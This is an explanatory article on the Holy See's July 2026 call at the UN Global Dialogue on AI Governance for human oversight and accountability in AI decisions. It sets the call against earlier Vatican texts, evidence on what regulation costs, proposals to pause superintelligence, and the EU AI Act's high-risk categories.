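# The Vatican's July 2026 call for robust AI governance at the UN: what it asks for and what meeting it would take

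## The statement, the speaker and the UN meeting

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero represents the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in Geneva. On 7 July 2026 he issued a short statement on governing artificial intelligence (AI) for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN discussion forum that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. He called for "robust governance" of AI and said this did not mean placing limits on it "as obstacles for their own sake".

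The Holy See's Geneva mission published the text as a PDF. The fullest press account is *Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity* (de Carvalho, 2026), from Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Catholic Culture's shorter *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* quotes the passage on human oversight more exactly.

### What Balestrero asked for

His delegation welcomed the meeting because "we are living through an epochal transformation that touches every sphere of life", and argued that such a deep change needs a political response "commensurate with its magnitude". The Holy See (2025) had already used the phrase "epochal transformation" in a papal message to a Geneva AI summit in July 2025, where it said the transformation required "responsibility and discernment". The 2026 call for a political response is a shift in emphasis, since the earlier message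 also mentioned the "regulatory frameworks" needed to uphold human values.

Balestrero calls governance a "prerequisite" for technological progress that serves all humanity and respects both the "inalienable God-given dignity" of every person and the common good. In Catholic social teaching, the common good means the social conditions that let all people, and the groups they belong to, flourish. A policy that enriches most people by ruining a few does not serve the common good, even if it produces the largest total benefit. An AI system could therefore fail to meet Balestrero's standard even if it raised average incomes or cut average waiting times.

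Balestrero then turned to the use of AI in decisions. Good governance, he wrote, means using AI without "outsourcing or surrendering responsibility to an algorithm". In the next sentence, which Catholic Culture quotes as beginning with "Therefore", he wrote that every critical choice made by an automated system must be subject to human oversight. Such oversight means review by a person able to change or stop what the system does. The "Therefore" presents oversight as the means by which people keep hold of responsibility, so a reviewer who can only watch would not be enough, because the system would in effect be making the decision. Balestrero added that speed and efficiency should not outweigh the effect on human lives, which rules out the most likely excuse for dropping the reviewer. Neither report quotes a definition of "critical", although that definition would determine which choices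 require oversight.

This rests on Balestrero's claim that full moral causality "belongs only to personal agents and not to artificial ones". A program can cause harm, for example by wrongly turning down a loan, but on this view the full moral cause of an act must be someone who understands the act, could have chosen otherwise and can answer for it. If no program meets that description, the blame for harm done by a program falls either on a person or on nobody. Balestrero concluded that responsibility for the use of AI "must remain with human decision-makers", with accountability at every stage.

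The Holy See had already said in its 2025 message that AI can simulate aspects of human reasoning but "cannot replicate moral discernment". *Antiqua et nova* (2025), its long doctrinal note on AI, offered the Church's view of the human person as a contribution to the public debate. A secular reader can drop the words "God-given" and keep the argument, since many lawyers and philosophers also think that software cannot bear blame. A reader who expects future AI systems to become moral agents will reject the premise, but still needs to know who is accountable for the systems in use today.

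The premise establishes that some person must answer, but not which one. An AI product usually involves several organisations, with a developer that builds the model and a deployer that puts it to use in a bank or a hospital. Balestrero therefore asked for transparency in automated decision-making, to create a chain of accountability "tracing responsibility from developers to deployers" at each stage of a system's life. De Carvalho presents this demand as an echo of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in late May 2026, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out formal teaching for the whole Church and often for readers outside it.

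The last two demands concern institutions. Balestrero wanted forms of cooperation that respect the different levels of the global community and create common frameworks, to "ensure joint responsibility for the common good". He also warned that technology can do far more damage when it is "in the hands of a few powerful corporations", especially where there is "an obvious lack of ethical frameworks and of institutions" able to cope.

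In that last passage, Balestrero argued that concentration multiplies harm and that missing institutions make this worse. He did not call large companies wrong in themselves, and in the quoted words he did not propose breaking them up or taxing them. He presumably saw the common frameworks he had just asked for as the remedy, because he introduced the warning with "in this regard", straight after the passage on cooperation.

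Neither report quotes him naming a treaty, an agency or a deadline. That is normal for a short diplomatic text, and the lack of detail makes it easy for governments to say they agree.

### In whose name he wrote

Headlines tend to use "the Vatican" for two separate legal persons, the Holy See and Vatican City State. The Holy See is the pope together with the offices through which he governs the Church. It has its own standing in international law and conducts diplomacy, which includes signing treaties and sending and receiving ambassadors. Vatican City State covers about half a square kilometre in Rome. Italy recognised it in the Lateran Treaty of 1929 so that the Holy See would have its own territory. The State administers that territory and belongs in its own name to a few technical bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

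The Holy See and Vatican City State both made statements in Geneva that week. Balestrero's text of 7 July was the Holy See's. On 9 July Sister Raffaella Petrini, who heads the State's administration, addressed a ministerial roundtable on AI strategy at the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on digital development. Vatican City State (2026) published her speech as its own statement.

Balestrero is an apostolic nuncio, the title of the pope's ambassadors, who are normally archbishops. Vatican City State (2026) lists him as Permanent Observer to the UN Office and specialised agencies in Geneva, observer to the World Trade Organization, and the Holy See's representative to the International Organization for Migration. His statements in these roles give a government's position and don't have the teaching authority that an encyclical has for Catholics, which may be one reason he relied on *Magnifica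 Humanitas*.

The Holy See has never joined the UN as a member. It has been a Permanent Observer since 1964, and in July 2004 the General Assembly set out what that allows in resolution 58/314. The Holy See may:

- speak in the Assembly's general debate, and put its name on the speakers' list for any agenda item, after the last member state;
- reply to other speakers;
- have its communications circulated directly as official documents;
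- raise points of order about proceedings that involve it, though it may not challenge the chair's ruling;
- co-sponsor draft resolutions that refer to it, which go to a vote only if a member state asks for one.

The Holy See may not vote or put forward candidates. The same rights apply at international conferences held under the Assembly's auspices. Lacking a vote is a handicap in most UN bodies, but it matters very little at the Global Dialogue, because nobody votes there.

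### What kind of meeting it was

The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024 together with a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. UN Geneva's *AI Governance* (2026) traces the idea back to a warning that Secretary-General António Guterres gave the General Assembly in 2017 and to a UN advisory body that called for global governance of AI in 2023. The Compact provided the mandate, and the Assembly set the working rules in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reports that under these rules the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside a larger UN conference in Geneva or New York. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

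Most of the detailed discussion took place in four thematic clusters:

1. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
2. the gap between countries that have AI skills and infrastructure and those that lack them;
3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and ways of making different countries' rules work together;
4. human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

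Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the UN was looking for people to lead these discussions. Each cluster had two chairs, one from a member state and one from outside government. The sessions opened with short expert contributions and a panel. States and other participants who had signed up in advance could then speak.

The fourth cluster bears most directly on Balestrero's text. The United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, which sets out the cluster's programme, takes one of its two subjects from the Dialogue's mandate: the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, in a manner that complies with international law. Balestrero asked for all of these and also used the word "robust", though he applied it to governance. States had therefore put his central demands on the agenda, at least in their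 wording, before he made them. He added a reason, that only persons can be fully responsible, and a complaint about corporate concentration, which appears nowhere in the titles of the four clusters.

The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Resolution 79/325 created it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing practice. On the second morning Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told delegates that it was "not a top-down platform" and described it as a "horizontal facilitation", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Its written result is a summary, which the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for writing after the meeting. States did not negotiate the text, so it commits no government to anything. Balestrero's demands could become law only through national parliaments,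 regional bodies such as the EU, or a new treaty.

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and report to the Dialogue each year, but do not prescribe policy. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, who co-chaired the third cluster, said, "The panel provides the evidence, the dialogue provides the direction."

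The Panel presented its first report on the morning of 6 July, right after the opening ceremony, according to the session list in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UN Geneva reports that the Panel had already warned in June of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether caused by the systems themselves or by people misusing them.

In a statement of 19 June, before the meeting, the Holy See Mission (2026) in New York welcomed the Panel's task of producing evidence-based assessments and hoped that the first report would inform the discussions in Geneva. It quoted *Magnifica Humanitas* on the difficulty of judging technologies that are "not yet fully predictable". In his July statement, Balestrero says little about how to find out what AI systems do to people. In June, the Mission had assigned that work to the scientists.

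### Whether he delivered it aloud

The reports disagree on whether the statement was a speech or a written text. De Carvalho wrote for Vatican News that it "was released on the occasion of" the Dialogue, which suggests a written text. Catholic Culture described Balestrero as "addressing" the meeting. The Spanish desk of Vatican News also placed the appeal "en su intervención" (in his speech) during the Dialogue, in a summary that survives in Redes Cristianas' *El progreso tecnológico debe estar al servicio de toda la humanidad*.

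The UN's transcripts only partly answer the question. On the afternoon of 7 July, the co-chairs resumed the list of government speakers from the day before. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows them calling 27 speakers, from Germany to Namibia, and the Holy See is not among them. The co-chairs then ran out of time and apologised to the delegations they had not reached. Earlier in the session, one co-chair had reminded delegations that they could email their statements for publication on the Dialogue's website.

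This evidence is consistent with Balestrero having prepared a speech that he never got to give. That would be more likely if the co-chairs followed the Assembly's practice of placing the Holy See after the last member state, but it is unclear whether they did. He may instead have spoken earlier, since the government segment began on 6 July and the thematic sessions on the morning of 7 July also took remarks from the floor. The session on human oversight would have been a natural place for this text. The transcripts are also weaker evidence than minutes would be, because the UN produces them by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. It remains unclear whether he delivered the statement, so it is safer to say that it was "issued".

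### The papal message of the following day

On Wednesday 8 July, Balestrero did speak in public in Geneva, but at a different event, the AI for Good Global Summit. The ITU organises this yearly conference with other UN agencies, and the Swiss government co-hosts it. The Dialogue had been deliberately held back-to-back with the summit. At the summit, Balestrero read out a greeting from Pope Leo XIV, signed by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's Secretary of State. The Vatican published the greeting at the same time, as reported in Kathpress' *Vatikan wirkt mit beim KI-Gipfel in Genf*.

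The official text, the Holy See Press Office's *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), introduced the encyclical to an audience of engineers, officials and business people. In it the pope assured participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" at an "epochal turning point". According to Kathpress, he said the encyclical grew out of conversations with scientists and engineers who work enthusiastically on technologies that can relieve suffering. He said it was also prompted by worry over the misuse of algorithms and the loss of human control in critical areas.

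With the Vatican City State speech on 9 July, that makes three texts in three days.

| Date (July 2026) | Text | In whose name | Meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Statement by Archbishop Balestrero | Holy See | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 8 | Message signed by Cardinal Parolin, read by Balestrero | Pope Leo XIV | AI for Good Global Summit |
| 9 | Address by Sister Raffaella Petrini | Vatican City State | WSIS Forum |

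The papal message and the statement of 7 July are easy to confuse because Archbishop Balestrero was involved in both, on consecutive days in the same city, and both texts use the word "epochal". National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN*, a report on the papal message, adds that the Holy See's mission "also participated in the summit" by publishing a statement on the need for more human oversight of autonomous systems. That description fits the 7 July statement, which Balestrero issued for the Dialogue rather than the summit. The mistake makes a diplomat's demands to governments look like part of a pope's greeting to a technology conference. The demand for oversight of every critical choice and the warning about a few powerful corporations come from the 7 July statement.

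## Working out what "robust governance" asks for

By robust governance, Balestrero wrote, he did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake". He rejected only limits that have no purpose beyond getting in the way, though the sentence is easy to misread as rejecting all limits.

In his next sentence, Balestrero names the purposes that would justify a limit. Robust governance, in the wording that de Carvalho quotes, keeps technological progress "meaningfully oriented towards a broader horizon", in which it serves all humanity and respects human dignity and the common good. Together the two sentences give a test for restrictions on AI. Anyone who wants one must be able to say whom it protects. A rule that hospitals may not send patients home solely on a program's recommendation would pass, but a registration fee on every program would fail if the money funded no inspections.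 A rule that a government writes to shield a national company from foreign rivals is a harder case. It has a purpose, so it is not an obstacle for its own sake, but Balestrero doesn't list that purpose and would presumably reject the rule too.

If Balestrero had meant "no limits on AI", he would have contradicted himself within a few sentences, because he also asks for limits. If every critical choice needs human oversight, a bank or hospital may not let one take effect unless someone was in a position to stop it. That takes time and paid staff, which Balestrero accepted when he wrote that speed and efficiency should not come before the effect on human lives. Under his demand for transparency, a developer that can't explain how its system reaches decisions would have to change the system or keep it from being used for critical choices.

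The sentence is still easy to misread. Catholic Culture printed all of it in its news item, but the page's short description, the kind of text search engines show under a headline, breaks off at "placing limits on AI as o". Someone who saw only that description could write the headline "Vatican wants no limits on AI" in good faith.

On its own, though, the sentence concedes very little, because hardly anybody proposes obstacles for their own sake. The disputes are over rules that have a good purpose but serious drawbacks, and Balestrero did not say how to weigh one against the other. His word "critical" helps somewhat by limiting the duty of oversight to some choices, but he did not define it. The sentence is probably best read as reassurance to governments and companies that expect the Church to be hostile to technology.

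### The Holy See's record since 2020

In its other texts on AI, the Holy See has asked for regulation for years and has called for outright bans in a few cases.

The earliest and mildest of these texts is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, issued in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. In a statement to a UN meeting on 6 May 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York listed its principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign face no penalty for breaking the principles. But the Rome Call did encourage new forms of regulation, especially for technologies such as facial recognition that carry a higher risk to human rights. The Mission presented the Rome Call as a help to lawmakers who must "balance AI innovation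 and regulation", and told the meeting that the international community has "an important responsibility to regulate the use of AI".

Pope Francis went further in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, urging states to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. He added that regulation should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, which is close to Balestrero's later point that rules can have a constructive purpose. In a passage on the "sense of limit", Francis also warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves.

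In June 2024 Pope Francis asked G7 leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately to ban their use. These weapons can pick out and attack a target without a person's intervention. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said.

*Antiqua et nova*, which the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture issued together in January 2025, repeats that appeal at no. 100. For civilian uses, it asks instead for regulatory frameworks that keep organisations accountable for what they do with AI (no. 46). The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* points out that *Antiqua et nova* also applies subsidiarity to AI. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should do only what lower ones cannot do adequately, which here means spreading regulatory decisions across several levels of society. That rules out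 a single world regulator for everything, but leaves room for a treaty on matters that no country can handle alone.

In *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State*, sent to the AI for Good summit in July 2025, Parolin (2025) asked for regulatory frameworks "centered on the human person" that go beyond "utility or efficiency", and for "coordinated local and global governance". The message contains no ban. Parolin also wrote that people who use AI systems share responsibility with those who develop and manage them.

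The Holy See made its most specific demand two months later, on 25 September 2025, when Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect its foreign minister, addressed the UN Security Council. *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (Gallagher, 2025) called for an immediate moratorium, or temporary halt, on the "development or use" of autonomous weapons, and for a legally binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death "under meaningful human control". Gallagher needed both because states take years to negotiate a treaty, and without a halt armies could field the weapons in the meantime. His moratorium would cover development as well as use, whereas Francis had asked the G7 to ban use but only to reconsider development.

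He was less definite about nuclear weapons, warning that putting AI into nuclear command and control brings "new unknown risks" but not asking for a ban. He then told the Council that some applications "cross inviolable boundaries that must never be breached", and gave the example of technology that replaces human judgment in matters of life and death. The debate was about war, but those words would also cover a hospital program that decided which patient got the last ventilator.

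The demands for a ban on autonomous weapons and for oversight of other AI systems rest on the same premise. Gallagher justified the moratorium on the grounds that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and Balestrero justified oversight on the grounds that only persons can be full moral causes. A bank can add a human reviewer to a lending program and keep using it. But an autonomous weapon, by definition, strikes without a reviewer, and letting a person stop each strike would make it a different weapon, so requiring oversight amounts to a ban. A wrongly refused borrower can also appeal, unlike someone who has been killed.

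The New York statements of 2026 are gentler. On 7 May the Holy See Mission (2026) asked for trustworthy, secure and transparent algorithms, warned against depending too much on AI for decisions and recommended digital literacy. On 19 June the Mission said states should see a rigorous assessment of risk "not as an obstacle to progress, but as an act of responsibility". Balestrero's sentence, less than three weeks later, has nearly the same structure. The June speaker also gave a reason for urgency, a "widening gap" between fast technological change and slower norms and institutions.

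Cardinal Parolin's speech of 23 September 2026 is the best evidence against the "no limits" reading. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development* reports that he told a UN meeting on AI and human development that it was "necessary to embrace the concept of limits". He conceded that this "may initially seem contrary to the very idea of progress". Parolin is the Holy See's Secretary of State, ranks above Balestrero and spoke eleven weeks after him, which makes it hard to argue that the Holy See opposes limits.

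"Limit" also has a second meaning in these texts. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, a report by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, covers the launch of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. It describes how Cardinal Fernández, the head of the doctrine department, found in the encyclical a view of limitation as part of what a person is, whereas many people think of progress as overcoming human limitations. Limits of that kind, such as ageing or dependence, are facts about human beings, and no parliament can legislate them. Parolin may have had some of this in mind, but he brought in limits straight after saying that technologies are advancing unpredictably and that their long-term effects are hard to assess, which is a reason for caution about the technology itself. He named no particular limit, so his speech supports restrictions only in principle.

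| Date | Text | Ban or moratorium | Other rules or guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2020 | Rome Call | None | Voluntary principles; new regulation encouraged |
| Jan 2024 | Francis, peace message | None | Binding treaty on AI |
| June 2024 | Francis at the G7 | Ban on using autonomous weapons | Human control of weapons |
| Jan 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* | Repeats Francis's appeal on weapons | Accountability; decisions at several levels |
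| July 2025 | Parolin | None | Regulatory frameworks; local and global governance |
| Sept 2025 | Gallagher | Immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons | Binding instrument on human control |
| May 2026 | Holy See Mission | None | Trustworthy algorithms; digital literacy |
| June 2026 | Holy See Mission | None | Scientific assessment of risks |
| July 2026 | Balestrero | None | Oversight, accountability, common frameworks |
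| Sept 2026 | Parolin at the UN | None named | Acceptance of limits; international governance |

Pope Leo later told AI researchers at the Vatican, on 30 October 2026, that machines are tools, and that states should not grant them legal status or hand them life-or-death decisions, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Denying machines legal status is a different kind of prohibition, because it restricts lawmakers rather than what engineers may build. It also supports accountability, since a company can't shift blame onto a program that the law doesn't recognise as a person.

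### What *Magnifica Humanitas* asks for

The encyclical Balestrero drew on explains the word "robust" better than his own text does. At no. 106 Leo listed four requirements: "robust legal frameworks", independent oversight, users who know what they are dealing with, and a political system that does not give up its own responsibility. He quoted the passage on 21 August 2026 to a network of Catholic members of parliament (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). He told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", and credited the idea to a speech Francis gave to the same network in 2021. Balestrero's disclaimer is therefore at least five years old, and both popes accompanied it with a request for laws.

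The four items in no. 106 serve different purposes. Legal frameworks make the duties binding, which the Rome Call could not do. Independent oversight means someone other than the company checks whether it has carried out those duties. Informed users can notice a bad decision and contest it, provided someone tells them that a machine took part. The clause about politics addresses legislatures that leave the rules to the industry because the subject seems too technical. A country could pass a strict law and still fall short of no. 106 if it gave the inspectors no staff, or if citizens never learned that the law applied to them.

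In no. 107 Leo called for open discussion of "the ethical frameworks involved" when developers build values into AI systems, and he wanted society to subject those frameworks to "shared standards of social justice". A company that runs a chatbot has to decide, for example, how it should answer a teenager who asks about suicide or a voter who asks about a candidate. Those decisions affect a very large number of people who had no part in making them. In his August address Leo said oversight could operate at local, national and international level, and should ensure that no "single ideology or interest" dictates the values inside the systems. This gives legislators a say in the content of AI products, but a government that can inspect the values in a chatbot can also impose its own. Leo's warning about a single ideology applies to states as much as to companies, though he did not resolve this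 problem in that address.

Leo holds that responsibility begins before anyone uses the system. In no. 104, which the Holy See Mission quoted in June, he wrote that people must examine a system's design, and the idea of the human person that its data and models contain, as well as whether it is put to good or bad use. A hiring program, for example, might rank applicants by how closely they resemble past employees. The manager who uses it may have good intentions, but the designer has already decided that future staff should resemble the old staff. On this view, the manager's intentions don't excuse the designer, and inspection has to begin before the program is used.

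The argument about pace rests mainly on the remark in no. 4, which the Mission also quoted in June, about how hard it is to judge technologies that nobody can fully predict. A government could respond by slowing the technology until there is enough evidence to judge it, or by letting development continue and strengthening the bodies that detect and correct harm. The four requirements of no. 106 fit the second policy, but they would be just as useful to a government that chose the first.

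The encyclical addresses private power in several places. In August Leo cited nos. 95, 150 and 171 when he described a "subtle form of domination" by algorithms that determine who is seen, by platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and by employers who put optimising systems above workers' dignity. He cited nos. 178–179 on poorer nations that come to depend on richer ones for technology, and warned of a new "ideological or economic colonialism". The Associated Press summed up the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good ahead of profit.

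An encyclical also carries more weight than earlier texts such as *Antiqua et nova*, which came from two Vatican departments. According to the comprehensive reading, *Magnifica Humanitas* brought AI into Catholic social teaching with the "full magisterial weight" of a papal encyclical, meaning the Church's official teaching authority. Catholics who sit in parliaments may feel bound by that. Other governments have no such obligation and would have to be persuaded of the demands on their merits.

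### Whether safeguards hold back progress

Balestrero's disclaimer can be defended in two ways. One is to count only changes that serve people as progress, so that a rule that stops a harmful system doesn't stop progress. This is consistent and fits the way he uses the word, but it wins the argument by definition, so it won't persuade a company that has just had to withdraw a product.

The practical defence is more useful. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the International Development Law Organization, an intergovernmental body that promotes the rule of law, made it in Geneva, using medicines and aircraft as examples. People take pills they can't test and board planes they can't inspect because a regulator has checked them. Without that assurance, many would stay away or stick to famous brands, and a new company with a good product would struggle to find customers.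 Common safety rules also protect a careful manufacturer from a rival that skimps on safety to lower its prices. So a safeguard can enlarge a market even though it burdens every firm in it.

The history of medicines supports this only in part. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) reported in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He blamed the law for the fall. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. The pharmaceutical industry still shows that strict rules and a thriving business can exist together, though the rules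 may have reduced the number of new drugs.

Aircraft are also an awkward comparison because a regulator certifies a design, and the manufacturer then builds many copies of it. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, and its customers use the model for jobs that nobody tested. The regulator must either examine the system again after each change or examine how the company works and trust the results. Under those conditions, ensuring safety probably costs more per product or provides less certainty.

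Some evidence on the economic costs of digital rules comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modeled how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose among them. Using this model, they estimated that the law reduced both total app use and consumer surplus (the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third in the long run.

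The loss of new apps matters more than the departures. Nobody knows in advance which app will become popular, so a law that discourages half of all launches also prevents some future successes. Users can't miss an app that never existed, so this loss gets almost no political attention.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to AI. The study compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app store at the time could have affected the count. Its estimate of consumer surplus leaves out gains in privacy, and its conclusion includes the proviso "whatever the privacy benefits of GDPR". The GDPR also applies to any app that handles personal data, even a hobbyist's flashlight app with ads, while Balestrero's duty of oversight applies only to critical choices, which under a sensible definition would exclude most AI products. And because his standard is the common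 good and not the largest total benefit, a law that deprived millions of people of a slightly better game but saved a few thousand from wrongly losing benefits could meet his standard even if it failed the economists' test.

But one version of the objection is harder for him to set aside, because it draws on his own concerns. The cost of compliance is largely fixed, since a firm needs much the same lawyers and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, though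 the change lasted among advertising suppliers. A government that carelessly followed Balestrero's advice on oversight could therefore strengthen the "few powerful corporations" that he warned about.

Herbosch (2026) is the more recent guide to rules on AI itself, but it is a legal analysis and gives no comparable estimate. It compares the EU's AI Act, a broad law built on stated values, with a proposal that would have suspended AI regulation in the United States (unlike Gallagher's moratorium, which would halt weapons). After examining how each approach affects discrimination and legal liability, Herbosch concludes that both fail to achieve their aims and in some respects undermine them. Herbosch calls having to choose between safety and innovation a "false choice".

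This supports Balestrero against those who want no rules, because suspending AI regulation doesn't remove the harm or the lawsuits, and may make it harder for companies to predict what courts will do. But it doesn't support a government that thinks any broad law will do. If Herbosch is right, whether a rule protects anyone depends on its details, which the Holy See's texts mostly leave out. The evidence from medicines and apps shows that safeguards have downsides, but it is still defensible to say that they need not stop innovation, which is all Balestrero's sentence requires.

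### Calls to slow or prohibit development

Other critics would find robust governance far too weak. Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that people should choose not to build superhuman general-purpose AI. Such systems would beat humans at cognitive tasks in general, as today's programs already do in certain fields. He expected them to upend society and to be "uncontrollable in several senses", and thought humanity might cross the threshold irreversibly within years.

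Aguirre's remedy is a hard limit on computation, which states would set nationally and internationally and verify through security features in the hardware. Developers make the most capable models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. These chips are expensive and sit in large data centres, so a government can find them more easily than it can judge the abilities of a piece of software. However, computation is only an indirect measure of danger. As researchers learn to do more with less computation, a fixed limit would allow more capable systems, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

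The Institute has twice taken similar demands to the public. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

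Aguirre's argument bears on Balestrero's because people can oversee a system only if they can stop it. Suppose Aguirre is right that some future systems would escape control. Nobody could then oversee their critical choices, so Balestrero's rule would forbid putting them in charge of such choices. If the danger arose as soon as a developer built the system, whatever its intended use, the only way to satisfy the rule would be not to build it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Balestrero neither accepted nor denied Aguirre's prediction. People who reject a ban usually dispute the prediction, because they expect engineers to find ways of keeping control.

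The disclaimer about limits does not rule out Aguirre's proposal either. He wants a ceiling on computation to keep human beings in control of their future, so it would not be an obstacle for its own sake. A government could adopt the ceiling and still agree with every quoted word of the July statement.

Other Vatican texts take the danger seriously without endorsing this remedy. In their discussion of war at no. 101 of *Antiqua et nova*, the two departments wrote that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk", a threat to the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and that the danger "demands serious attention". In September 2026 researchers' warnings set off a wider public argument about a pause. Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". Cardinal Parolin responded with a call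 for international cooperation, according to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*. Dulle (2026) reported in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* that Leo, taking questions on the flight home from France on 28 September, was not "in panic mode" about a catastrophe but also said that "we can't just sit back".

Leo replied more fully at the Vatican meeting of 30 October, which the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored with the Pontifical Academy for Life. He agreed with Aguirre on one important point, that the future of AI is not predetermined and depends on what developers and political leaders choose now. Balestrero had made a similar point at an event on the encyclical on 2 October, saying that technology should not decide "what kind of future it is", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*. This view contradicts a common argument against any pause,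 that someone will build the systems whatever anyone else decides.

But Leo called the need for institutions "most urgent". He told the researchers that the principles are already known, but that the world lacks international bodies able to put them into practice. Associated Press quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. This could appeal to both camps. A government that wants a ceiling on computation needs inspectors whom other governments trust, and so does one that wants only reliable oversight of hospital software. This may help explain why campaigners for a prohibition were willing to share a platform with him. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Institute, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic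 Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

The reply is weakest on timing. Institutions take years to build, and companies keep training new models in the meantime. Putting institutions first without a halt in practice lets development run ahead of them, although the Holy See's own diplomats complained in June about the gap between technology and norms. Gallagher had addressed this problem for autonomous weapons by asking for an immediate moratorium and a treaty afterwards, but Balestrero did not propose the same sequence for AI in general. That difference needs explaining if the most advanced systems are as dangerous as autonomous weapons.

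## Keeping critical decisions under human oversight

A benefits office, bank or hospital that wants to keep every critical choice under human oversight, as Balestrero asked, must decide which choices are critical and whether a person approves each one beforehand or reviews it afterwards. It must name that person and give them the means to reject the machine's answer. It must then measure whether this oversight reduces the number of people affected by mistakes, because experiments show that overseers often miss a machine's errors and sometimes overturn its correct answers.

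### Which choices are critical

The closest legal equivalent to Balestrero's "critical choice" is the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by their capabilities. It prohibits a few practices, leaves most systems almost unregulated, and sets detailed requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk systems.

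A system is high-risk if its developer intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is part of a product whose safety an outside body must certify, such as many medical devices. Annex III covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and the examples in its *Essential Services* show how Annex III applies to some decisions about people.

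| Use of the system | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Granting, cutting or reclaiming public benefits | Yes |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud |
| Scoring a company from its own accounts | No |
| Ranking emergency calls | Yes |
| Helping officials examine asylum applications | Yes |
| Finding people who may need preventive care | No, unless the result affects who gets it |

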